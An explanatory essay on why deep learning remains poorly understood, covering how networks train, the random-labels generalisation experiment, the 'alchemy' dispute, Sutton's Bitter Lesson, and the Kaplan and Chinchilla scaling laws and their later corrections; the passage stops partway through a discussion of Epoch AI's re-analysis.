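# Understanding deep learning and scaling it up: why companies build models faster than anyone can explain them

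## What would it mean to understand deep learning?

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer learns a task from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes out the steps. Most of today's best-known AI systems use it, including chatbots, image generators, and programs that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions.

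Engineers know exactly how they set up and trained a network, but they mostly cannot say how the finished network does its job. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of Claude, a family of language models (networks that learn from text and produce it), do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

### How a network learns

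A network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. For a photograph, the input numbers are the colours of its pixels, and for text they stand for words or fragments of words. Between input and output are layers of small processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. A network with many layers is called "deep". Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

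According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network learns to detect edges through training, without an engineer telling it to look for them.

Training begins with random weights, and so with useless outputs. A program then repeats four steps, a huge number of times:

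1. It runs a batch of examples through the network.
2. It compares the outputs with the right answers and works out the loss, a single number that measures the error.
3. It calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
4. It moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

For a language model the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is whatever word came next, so nobody has to label anything by hand. In its simplest form the last step is one line of mathematics:

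$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. If a weight is 2, its slope is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, the number of examples in a batch, and the width of a layer. A training run's compute is the total amount of arithmetic it uses, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

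Companies train their large models in two stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with narrower sets of examples, or with a procedure that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to the same safety report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

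### What people know about a network, and what they don't

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide a deep learning system into four ingredients: the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the data, the task (the loss that training reduces) and the learning rule (the formula above, together with the starting weights and the hyperparameters). "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. Whoever runs the training can also record every weight, every neuron's output and every value of the loss during training, which is a more complete record than meteorologists have of the weather.

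They think the obstacle is complexity. The weights all change together, each change alters the effect of the others, and nobody has a simple description of natural data such as images or human writing. So three fairly basic things about a network remain unclear, even though a complete record of it is available.

One open question is why networks generalise, meaning why they do well on examples they never saw in training. Very large networks do well on new examples, even though classical statistics predicts that they should overfit. In that theory, more parameters give a model more freedom to fit its training examples too closely, like a wiggly line that passes through every dot on a chart but misses the next one. In 2018 the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues found that as certain models grew, their error on new examples fell, then rose, then fell again, a pattern known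 as double descent.

Some researchers doubt that this is a mystery. MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that Alicia Curth and her colleagues at Cambridge regarded double descent as an illusion. They argued that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that with a better measure the classical picture may still hold. Belkin thought his theory had the basics about right until models appeared that could handle 100 languages.

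It is also unclear what a given network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code, which any student can follow, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the knowledge is stored in millions of weights, and reading them does not explain how the network tells cats from dogs. For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding requires a compact description, and some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go. They suspect that recognising objects is closer to Go, because it depends on so many particular facts that follow from no rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

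The third gap is in predicting when a network will fail. Developers rate models on benchmarks, which are fixed tests that yield a score and a ranking. The safety report describes performance as "jagged" because systems that excel on difficult benchmarks also fail at some basic tasks. Results before release also often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because tests leave out many of the complications of real work. The report's evidence stops at the end of 2025, and scores have risen a good deal since, but higher scores alone don't show that benchmarks have become better at predicting failures.

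### Three levels of study

Researchers attack these gaps at different levels, which Simon and colleagues compare to physics, biology and psychology.

The physics of deep learning is the study of the training process. A typical question is why a network sometimes masters a task long after it seems to have stopped improving. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, came across this while trying to teach a language model to add. The models memorised the sums in the training data but failed on new ones. Then they accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and found that a model had learned to add. They and their colleagues named the effect grokking. In 2024 Lauro Langosco of Cambridge still saw no consensus about its cause. Simon and colleagues hope that theory at this level will grow into what they call learning mechanics, a mathematical account of training that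 predicts coarse, measurable quantities.

The biology of deep learning is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal features and circuits by which a trained network produces its outputs. For example, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) fully explains how a small model that writes Python code chooses a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of quoted text. The researchers had trained the model with most of its weights forced to zero. One part of the circuit responsible detects a quotation mark, and another identifies its type. A later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is about as good as an explanation gets, but it covers one very simple behaviour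 in a model far smaller than commercial ones, and it doesn't explain why training built that circuit and not another.

Psychology is the study of behaviour: what a model can do, what personality it shows, what goals it appears to pursue. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave an example that suits this level. Can a model that learned to solve mathematical problems in English, and that has otherwise read some French literature, solve mathematical problems in French? An experimenter can settle that by asking the model, without looking at a single weight. (The answer is yes, and Barak thinks that statistics cannot account for it.)

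Whether compact explanations exist may depend on the level of description. A physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms, and Simon and colleagues want a similar theory of training. Lillicrap and Kording considered the same analogy for brains and thought it misleading because brain cells, unlike gas atoms, are not interchangeable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any short description could perform the network's task, while Simon and colleagues want only a theory of aggregate quantities such as the loss. Such a theory could explain well how the loss falls without explaining how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

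### Predicting, explaining, controlling

"Understanding" also covers three abilities. Predicting means correctly saying what will happen. Explaining means saying what produces the outcome, well enough to work out what would happen if something were different. Controlling means bringing about the desired outcome.

People could predict eclipses long before they could explain them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device from ancient Greece, and the calendars of the Maya forecast eclipses with high precision. Their makers knew nothing of gravity or orbital mechanics and needed only the fact that eclipses recur in cycles. Newton's laws explain the same eclipses and also apply to falling apples, whose motion no one could predict from a table of past eclipses. Being able to explain eclipses still did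 not enable Newton to control them.

Shalyt and colleagues see the old pattern returning in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. Such networks are often more accurate than conventional simulations, although they contain no explicit equations for the motion of air. Scaling laws follow the same pattern in deep learning research. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute without explaining why the relationship holds.

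In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) found that researchers in many disciplines make the opposite mistake of simply assuming that a model with high explanatory power must predict well, and warned against it.

Even a bad explanation of how something works can suggest experiments that a table of accurate predictions does not. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) recounts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's comparison of ancient astronomers. The Babylonians predicted events in the sky far better than their Greek rivals, who imagined stars as fire showing through holes in tubes. But in this account, the Greek habit of picturing a mechanism led Eratosthenes to measure the size of the Earth. The Babylonian approach was still better for anyone who only wanted to predict the next eclipse.

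### Does anyone need the explanation?

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) interviewed a small group of experts, who disagreed about what it would mean to understand deep learning. The editors planned to repeat the survey as opinions changed, so the answers are best read as views from 2023.

Kyunghyun Cho, who works at New York University and on drug discovery at Genentech, compared models with medicines. Nobody knows exactly how most drugs work, he said. Doctors prescribe them because randomised trials have established that they work for a particular condition in a particular population, and he believed that developers could deploy deep learning in the same way. He still called interpretability "extremely useful", because knowing a drug's mechanism helps to predict which other patients it will help and what harm it might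 do. The comparison works best for a model with one job, such as reading a certain kind of scan. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined condition or population, so it is hard to say what the trial would be.

Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam was content with certification for each domain of use, and said he boards aeroplanes without knowing how their software works. He did allow that systems nobody can follow would be unacceptable for some uses, such as decisions that affect people's lives. The aeroplane is a slightly awkward example, because the engineers who wrote its software can presumably explain it, while those who build a neural network largely cannot explain how it works.

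Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disagreed. She called understanding the mechanisms behind behaviour "a central goal of any science" and expected it to reveal capabilities and limitations that nobody could find by watching behaviour alone. But she and Cho agreed that asking a language model to explain itself is no substitute for this understanding, because nothing guarantees that its explanation matches the process that produced its answer.

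Preetum Nakkiran, then at Apple, thought the argument mixed up science and engineering. Science aims to understand learning, engineering aims to build better learning systems, and those aims don't always align. He expected a rich theory to become useful to engineers eventually, but thought that trying too hard to make it useful sooner was a distraction. He also rejected the premise the editors put to him, that understanding had made no progress. He argued that people built bridges long before they had a full theory of solid mechanics, and that engineers who can guess what a design change will do to a network already understand something. Cho also rejected the premise, as did Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, who doubted that researchers would agree on what "a theory of deep learning" means.

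The practical dispute is about who should do this work, and at what cost to everything else. Frontier companies, those that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, have relied heavily on scaling, which means adding parameters, data and compute. A science of deep learning would aim to explain and predict how networks learn and behave, whether or not a product improved as a result. Three claims about the relation between the two need testing:

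1. Frontier companies cannot afford to work only on explanation.
2. What really holds the science back is research incentives, meaning the things that publication, hiring, funding and promotion reward.
3. A science of deep learning is possible, and is worth having alongside further scaling or instead of it.

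## How did practice get so far ahead of theory?

Theory was not always behind. The first mathematical models of neurons date from the middle of the 20th century, and according to Simon and colleagues, early theorists asked what such simple models could represent. Once learning systems had some practical success, theorists asked when a system that learns from a limited number of examples will also do well on new ones. They found a precise answer for simple models. Deep networks later did much better than that answer could explain, and engineers could keep building them without waiting for a new explanation.

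### A guarantee for simple models

The answer goes by the name of statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain it with mangoes. A buyer at a market wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Every mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier $h$ is a rule that marks part of the square as good. The buyer has already tried a sample $S$ of mangoes, so there are two error rates to think about:

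- $L_S(h)$ is the share of the sample that the rule gets wrong.
- $L_D(h)$ is the probability that the rule gets a new mango wrong.

The buyer cares about the error on new mangoes, but can calculate only the error on the sample. The theory assumes that the sampled and new mangoes come independently from the same source, $D$, about which the buyer may know nothing.

A low error on the sample means little by itself, because some rule will fit any sample perfectly and still go wrong everywhere else. (The buyer could just memorise the mangoes.) So the buyer has to settle beforehand on a limited class of rules, $\mathcal{H}$, such as all those that cut the square in two with a straight line. If the class is simple enough and the sample is large enough, then

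$\Pr\left[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H}\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$

In words, it is very likely that every rule in the class does about as well on new mangoes as on old ones. The small numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ define "about as well" and "very likely". "Simple enough" is defined by the capacity of the class, or its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points but never for four, so their capacity is three. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that the guarantee holds exactly when the capacity is finite, and it gets stronger as the capacity shrinks.

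Another version covers very flexible classes. The buyer arranges the rules in a series of increasingly large classes and adds a penalty to each rule's error, which grows with the capacity of the smallest class that contains the rule. The buyer then chooses a complicated rule over a simple one only if it fits the sample much better.

Neural networks did badly by this standard. Their capacity grows with the number of weights, and their loss has many valleys, so nobody could prove that training would find a good one. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun blames this attitude for the machine learning community's decision to abandon neural networks for over ten years, although they worked in practice. He had helped build them, so he is not a neutral source.

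In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It won by a wide margin, and the leading image-recognition groups switched to deep networks. They didn't need a theoretical guarantee to do this, because anyone can test a network by setting some photographs aside during training and counting its mistakes on them afterwards. Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2015 that when data are plentiful, many more methods will pass a test on real data than anyone can justify from first principles.

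Vapnik was sceptical of deep learning at a conference in Berlin that year, Lipton reported in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*. Vapnik suggested that ideas come from God or from the devil, and that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force. Deep learning seemed to him to have something of that brute force. He thought the real purpose of machine learning was to understand mechanism, which he compared to building a Stradivarius. Deep learning engineers were more like violinists, who can play beautifully without knowing how the instrument works.

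### Networks that memorise noise

Theorists trying to explain the new results looked for another sense in which trained networks are simple. In 2015, one group proposed measuring the size of the weights instead of their number. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed that short training is stable, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes the network's predictions.

Zhang and colleagues, including Bengio, Hardt and Recht, then ran a simple test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a ship might be labelled a frog, and trained the same networks with the same settings. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so the networks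 could only memorise them, which they did almost perfectly.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: accuracy on new photographs | Random labels: accuracy on training photographs | Random labels: accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
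| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks trained on random labels scored about 10 per cent on new photographs, the same as guessing. Memorising the labels took only a few times longer than ordinary training. The researchers also replaced the photographs with random dots, and the networks fitted those too. When they randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the random share rose, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels while memorising the rest. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels, though nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

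To see why this hurt, take Rademacher complexity, another standard measure of capacity:

$R(\mathcal{H}) = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \dfrac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$

The $\sigma_i$ are random labels, each +1 or −1, for the $n$ training examples $x_i$. The formula measures how well the best rule in the class can match those labels, averaged over all possible labelings. If the class is bad at fitting noise, the result is close to 0 and the guarantee is useful. Zhang and colleagues had essentially done this calculation by experiment, and for their networks the result was about 1, the maximum. At that value, the theory puts no limit on the error on new examples.

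The same reasoning applies to much more than one formula. Inception did about 14 percentage points worse on new photographs than on the ones it was trained on when the labels were true, and about 90 points worse when they were random. The network and training procedure were the same in both cases, so no explanation based on those alone can account for the difference. Stability in the 2015 sense doesn't depend on the labels, so Hardt and Recht had helped to refute their own explanation.

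That left regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights. Using two of them raised Inception's accuracy on new photographs from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, but the network was already accurate without them. Even with regularisation, the ImageNet network memorised about 90 per cent of its random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to learn random labels when large weights were penalised. Overall, regularisation seemed to improve generalisation modestly rather than being the reason for it.

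### Did one paper end the old theory?

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the boldest claim about the experiment's impact. LawrenceC, as the author signs the post, was a student in early 2016 and remembers cautious optimism that theorists would soon find the right measure of simplicity and derive useful guarantees from it. Zhang and colleagues destroyed that optimism. LawrenceC admits that the title exaggerates, since no single paper kills a field and this one did not affect many theoretical approaches.

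In the comments on the post, LawrenceC compares the old theorists with Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Sun and the Earth were about 20 million years old. Biologists already had evidence for a far greater age. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity or that mass can turn into energy, and no amount of work with the physics he had would have fixed his answer.

One reply is that textbook theory already allows for this. The version with penalties works for very flexible classes, and the ability to fit random labels doesn't contradict it. A theorist could say that training somehow favours simple rules when they fit, and produces complicated ones when the labels are noise. I think this is logically correct, but the hard part is still to define which rules count as simple and show that networks trained on real photographs end up with them. The size of the weights was an obvious candidate for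 a measure of simplicity, but Zhang and colleagues found a case where a model with larger weights made fewer mistakes on new examples.

Andrew Gordon Wilson goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), writing that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He reproduces the supposedly strange effects with simple linear models, including good performance after perfectly fitting noisy data, and explains them with decades-old frameworks. This shows fairly convincingly that the effects are not peculiar to deep networks. He grants that deep learning is mysterious in other ways.

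Sterkenburg and colleagues are more doubtful about explanations that appeal to simplicity. The classical theorem is about a simple class of models. In many of the newer accounts, training picks a simple model out of a huge class, for instance one with small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues find no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with success on new examples. They accept that the accounts may still be true, but think the familiar word "simplicity" makes it easy to overlook that this connection is assumed and needs an argument.

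The experiment ended the plan to explain deep learning by capacity alone, but LawrenceC still wants more theoretical work. Within days of the post, LawrenceC had become more positive about newer research on very wide networks. Simon and colleagues describe a shift from mathematics to science, in which theorists who used to prove what was possible now have to explain what they observe.

### The alchemy dispute

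In December 2017, Recht and Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had published there ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on methods that worked without knowing why.

His examples were mostly about gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains nearly every network. In one, it failed to settle at a minimum even on a network with two layers. In others, changing the order in which the computer added up numbers led to a very different solution. Computers round as they go, so the order slightly affects the total. Rahimi also complained that nobody understood why batch normalisation worked. This popular trick rescales the numbers inside a network during training, and it clearly helped.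 When Zhang and colleagues removed it from Inception, accuracy on new photographs dropped from 85.75 to 82 per cent.

Rahimi and Recht corrected some of this in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They reported that one striking failure was a software bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero. A colleague suspected that they had made the two-layer problem unreasonably hard, so they tried a much easier version and saw similar behaviour. They also wrote that Rahimi had panicked on stage and forgotten to say that batch normalisation works amazingly well.

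LeCun, who worked at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventing new methods is as legitimate a goal as understanding them. In the history of technology, invention has almost always come first, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also argued that contempt for unexplained methods had already led the field to neglect neural networks for a decade. Sticking to methods with a good theory when others work better, he said, is like looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He wrote that criticising practitioners for the state of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", and that anyone unhappy with the theory should work on it.

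In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht say that they want "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and that they are not asking anyone to slow down. They wanted controlled experiments like those of physicists, in a field where too many papers only reported a higher score. LeCun was right that requiring theoretical guarantees would have led the field to reject the 2012 network, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed such a requirement. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a researcher's blog post from the same week, noted that LeCun was answering points Rahimi had not made, but called LeCun's remarks about engineering important.

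They also made a practical argument, which LeCun's reply doesn't address. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so the designs they keep are the ones that suit gradient descent. A better optimiser, one that reduces the training error faster, can produce a network that does worse on new examples. A successful result therefore shows that a whole combination of choices worked together, which is little help to someone who wants to change one of them.

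The random-labels paper, which Recht had co-written a year earlier, is a good example of what he and Rahimi were asking for. It refuted several explanations with an experiment that was easy to run, without requiring anyone to give up a method that worked. Hutson reports in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and other collaborators presented further examples of the problem in April 2018.

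The word "alchemy" was less insulting than LeCun took it to be. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists made many practical discoveries, and says that cryptography was also alchemy until Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory.

### The bitter lesson

Vapnik had associated brute force with the devil. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), thought that it usually wins and that researchers should accept this. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues roughly as follows:

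1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so a little later than the end of a typical research project, far more of it is available.
2. Researchers tend to work as if the amount were fixed, and try to improve their systems by building in what people know about the task.
3. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computation.
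4. Time spent on building in knowledge is time not spent on methods that use more computation.
5. In the long run, therefore, the best results come from general methods that improve with more computation, above all search and learning.

His first example is the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

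These are all cases where computation won, and Sutton doesn't look for failures. The vision example is also less clear-cut than the others because, as he acknowledges, modern networks still use convolution. This builds in a small piece of human knowledge, that a cat looks much the same wherever it is in the picture. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Inception, which uses convolution, got 86 per cent of new photographs right. The larger of the plain networks, which don't use it, got 52 per cent with slightly more parameters. The two designs differ in other ways too, and Sutton could answer that more data and computation would narrow the gap. Still, his lesson seems to hold better for detailed knowledge than for broad assumptions of this kind.

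Sutton's argument is about what to build into a system, and it is no reason to avoid studying the system afterwards. Someone who accepts all of his premises could run the random-labels experiment without contradicting any of them. None of his cases is about whether explanation loses its value as computation grows, the way hand-built knowledge did. Unless it does, his fourth premise can't be extended to say that an hour spent on explanation is an hour lost to scaling.

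Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Lillicrap and Kording similarly suspect that no short list of rules can recognise objects. If Sutton is right, nobody will ever write a short description of what a large network knows. A theory of how it learns might still be possible, because the methods that discover this complexity, which Sutton wants researchers to concentrate on, could be simple.

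About a year later, scaling laws made the benefit of more computation predictable. But Sutton wanted systems that discover things as people do, not systems that contain what people have discovered. Today's chatbots learn largely from what people have written, so his essay was not a plan for them. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

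### Watt, Carnot and the boiler at Norwich

LeCun used the comparison with the steam engine to defend practice, and others have repeatedly used it since to support quite different conclusions. Simon and colleagues predict that deep learning will lead to a science, just as steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. Jesse Hoogland, who works on a mathematical theory of learning, uses the comparison as a warning.

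The dates support LeCun. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850. But Watt started from careful measurements. He experimented on a model of an older engine, found that most of its steam went into reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and solved that problem with a separate condenser. He could explain his improvement decades before there was a general theory, which is much closer to what Rahimi and Recht wanted than to the alchemy of trying things until they work. LeCun's other examples are also mixed. Radio came before information theory, as he says, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves.

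The analogy is weaker as a prediction. It shows that a theory can grow out of a technology that worked first, but not that this will happen again. People choose the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples because the theory did arrive, and they would leave out a technology that never got one. The analogy also gives no way to estimate how long a theory of deep learning will take.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI safety measures to those proposed for early steam engines. Engineers kept raising the pressure in their engines to get more work from the same fuel. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary select committee then recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. By Hoogland's account, the deeper theory came two to five decades later. He likens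 guardrails to safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests, and he doubts that such measures will be enough as models grow.

His story supports the warning about accidents better than it supports the need for theory. The committee's practical recommendations all came before thermodynamics and depended instead on a known danger that someone could measure. Engineers knew that too much pressure bursts a boiler, so they could test one above its working pressure and fit a valve that opened in time. They can't tell when a neural network is about to fail by measuring a single quantity like pressure. Hoogland says that larger models will predictably perform better overall, but that it is much harder to predict how any particular capability will change.

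## Why can companies scale models they cannot explain?

Companies rely on the pattern Hoogland describes, that larger models predictably perform better overall. Before an expensive training run, they train a series of much smaller models, plot each one's loss against its compute, and extend the line to predict the larger model's loss. They don't need to know why the points lie on a line. As long as this works, a company can put off explaining its models and still have a reasonable idea of how well a larger one will perform before paying to train it.

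### The formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor always reduced the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent, as long as there was plenty of data. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which makes it easy to extend to larger models. The network's shape hardly mattered. When the researchers changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and kept the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent.

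Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that covers model size and data together:

$L(N, D) = E + \dfrac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \dfrac{B}{D^{\beta}}$

- $L$ is the loss at the end of training. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all tokens, so a perfect predictor would score 0.
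- $N$ is the number of parameters.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text.
- $E$ = 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- $A$ = 406.4 and $\alpha$ = 0.34 set how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
- $B$ = 410.7 and $\beta$ = 0.28 do the same for having too little text.

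Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind took the three-part form from a standard way of dividing up prediction error, but they measured the five constants using more than 400 models. Theory for much simpler networks had suggested exponents of about 1/2, and the measured exponents were much lower.

### One budget, two ways to spend it

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The compute for a whole run is therefore

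$C \approx 6ND$

With a fixed budget, a company can have a larger model or more text, but only at the expense of the other. Take 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly what DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Here is that budget with a model of Gopher's size, and with one a quarter as large:

| | Larger model, less text | Smaller model, more text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, $N$ | 280 billion | 70 billion |
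| Tokens, $D = C/6N$ | 343 billion | 1.37 trillion |
| $E$ | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| $A/N^{0.34}$ | 0.0521 | 0.0835 |
| $B/D^{0.28}$ | 0.2419 | 0.1641 |
| Loss | 1.9840 | 1.9376 |

The smaller model loses 0.031 because of its size and gains 0.078 from the extra text, so it comes out 0.046 ahead. This means that it typically gives the correct next token about 5 per cent more probability. By the same formula, the larger model would need 734 billion tokens to catch up, and so a bit more than twice the compute. Anyone can do this calculation without knowing how either model stores what it has learned.

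Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. Chinchilla is also smaller than Gopher, so it costs less to run. Model size and the amount of training data may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the team also changed the optimiser, the numerical precision and the way the software splits text into tokens. They also had only two large runs to compare. In a test that used much less computation, though, a model of the size they recommended also beat one of the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

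### The advice that was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended making both roughly 3.2 times as large. By then, developers had largely followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but all three were trained on around 300 billion tokens. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, say the discrepancy led to vast amounts of compute being "used inefficiently".

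The disagreement comes down to one exponent, $a$, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute:

$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}$

Kaplan and colleagues had published 0.73, after adjusting a raw estimate of 0.88. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5. To see why, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied the older setup as closely as they could and then corrected it step by step, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets the exponent moved like this:

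| Setup | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute as well | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, which makes little difference in a large model but misses up to 90 per cent of the compute in a very small one. They also used the same warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, for every model. It was so long that small models needed extra text just to get through it. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with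 compute than it does.

Hoffmann and colleagues had the better scaling law but were mistaken about why the older one was worse. They thought the earlier team had gone wrong by not matching the learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the rate later in training, to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference, and they got the newer exponent without any decay.

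The close fit to a straight line would not have shown anyone that the slope partly reflected how the experimenters had set up their small models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the copy of the 2020 setup scored 0.999 and the fully corrected version scored 0.997.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into numbers, from their parameter counts, and this table makes up a large share of a tiny model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as those in the 2020 study, left out the same parameters, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also found that the relationship at this scale isn't really a power law, although a power law can fit a short stretch of it. They attribute more of the discrepancy to parameter counting than Porian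 and colleagues do, but both teams reject the explanation based on learning-rate decay.

### Correcting the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. The third, a formula with the published constants, gave about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, investigated the difference in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

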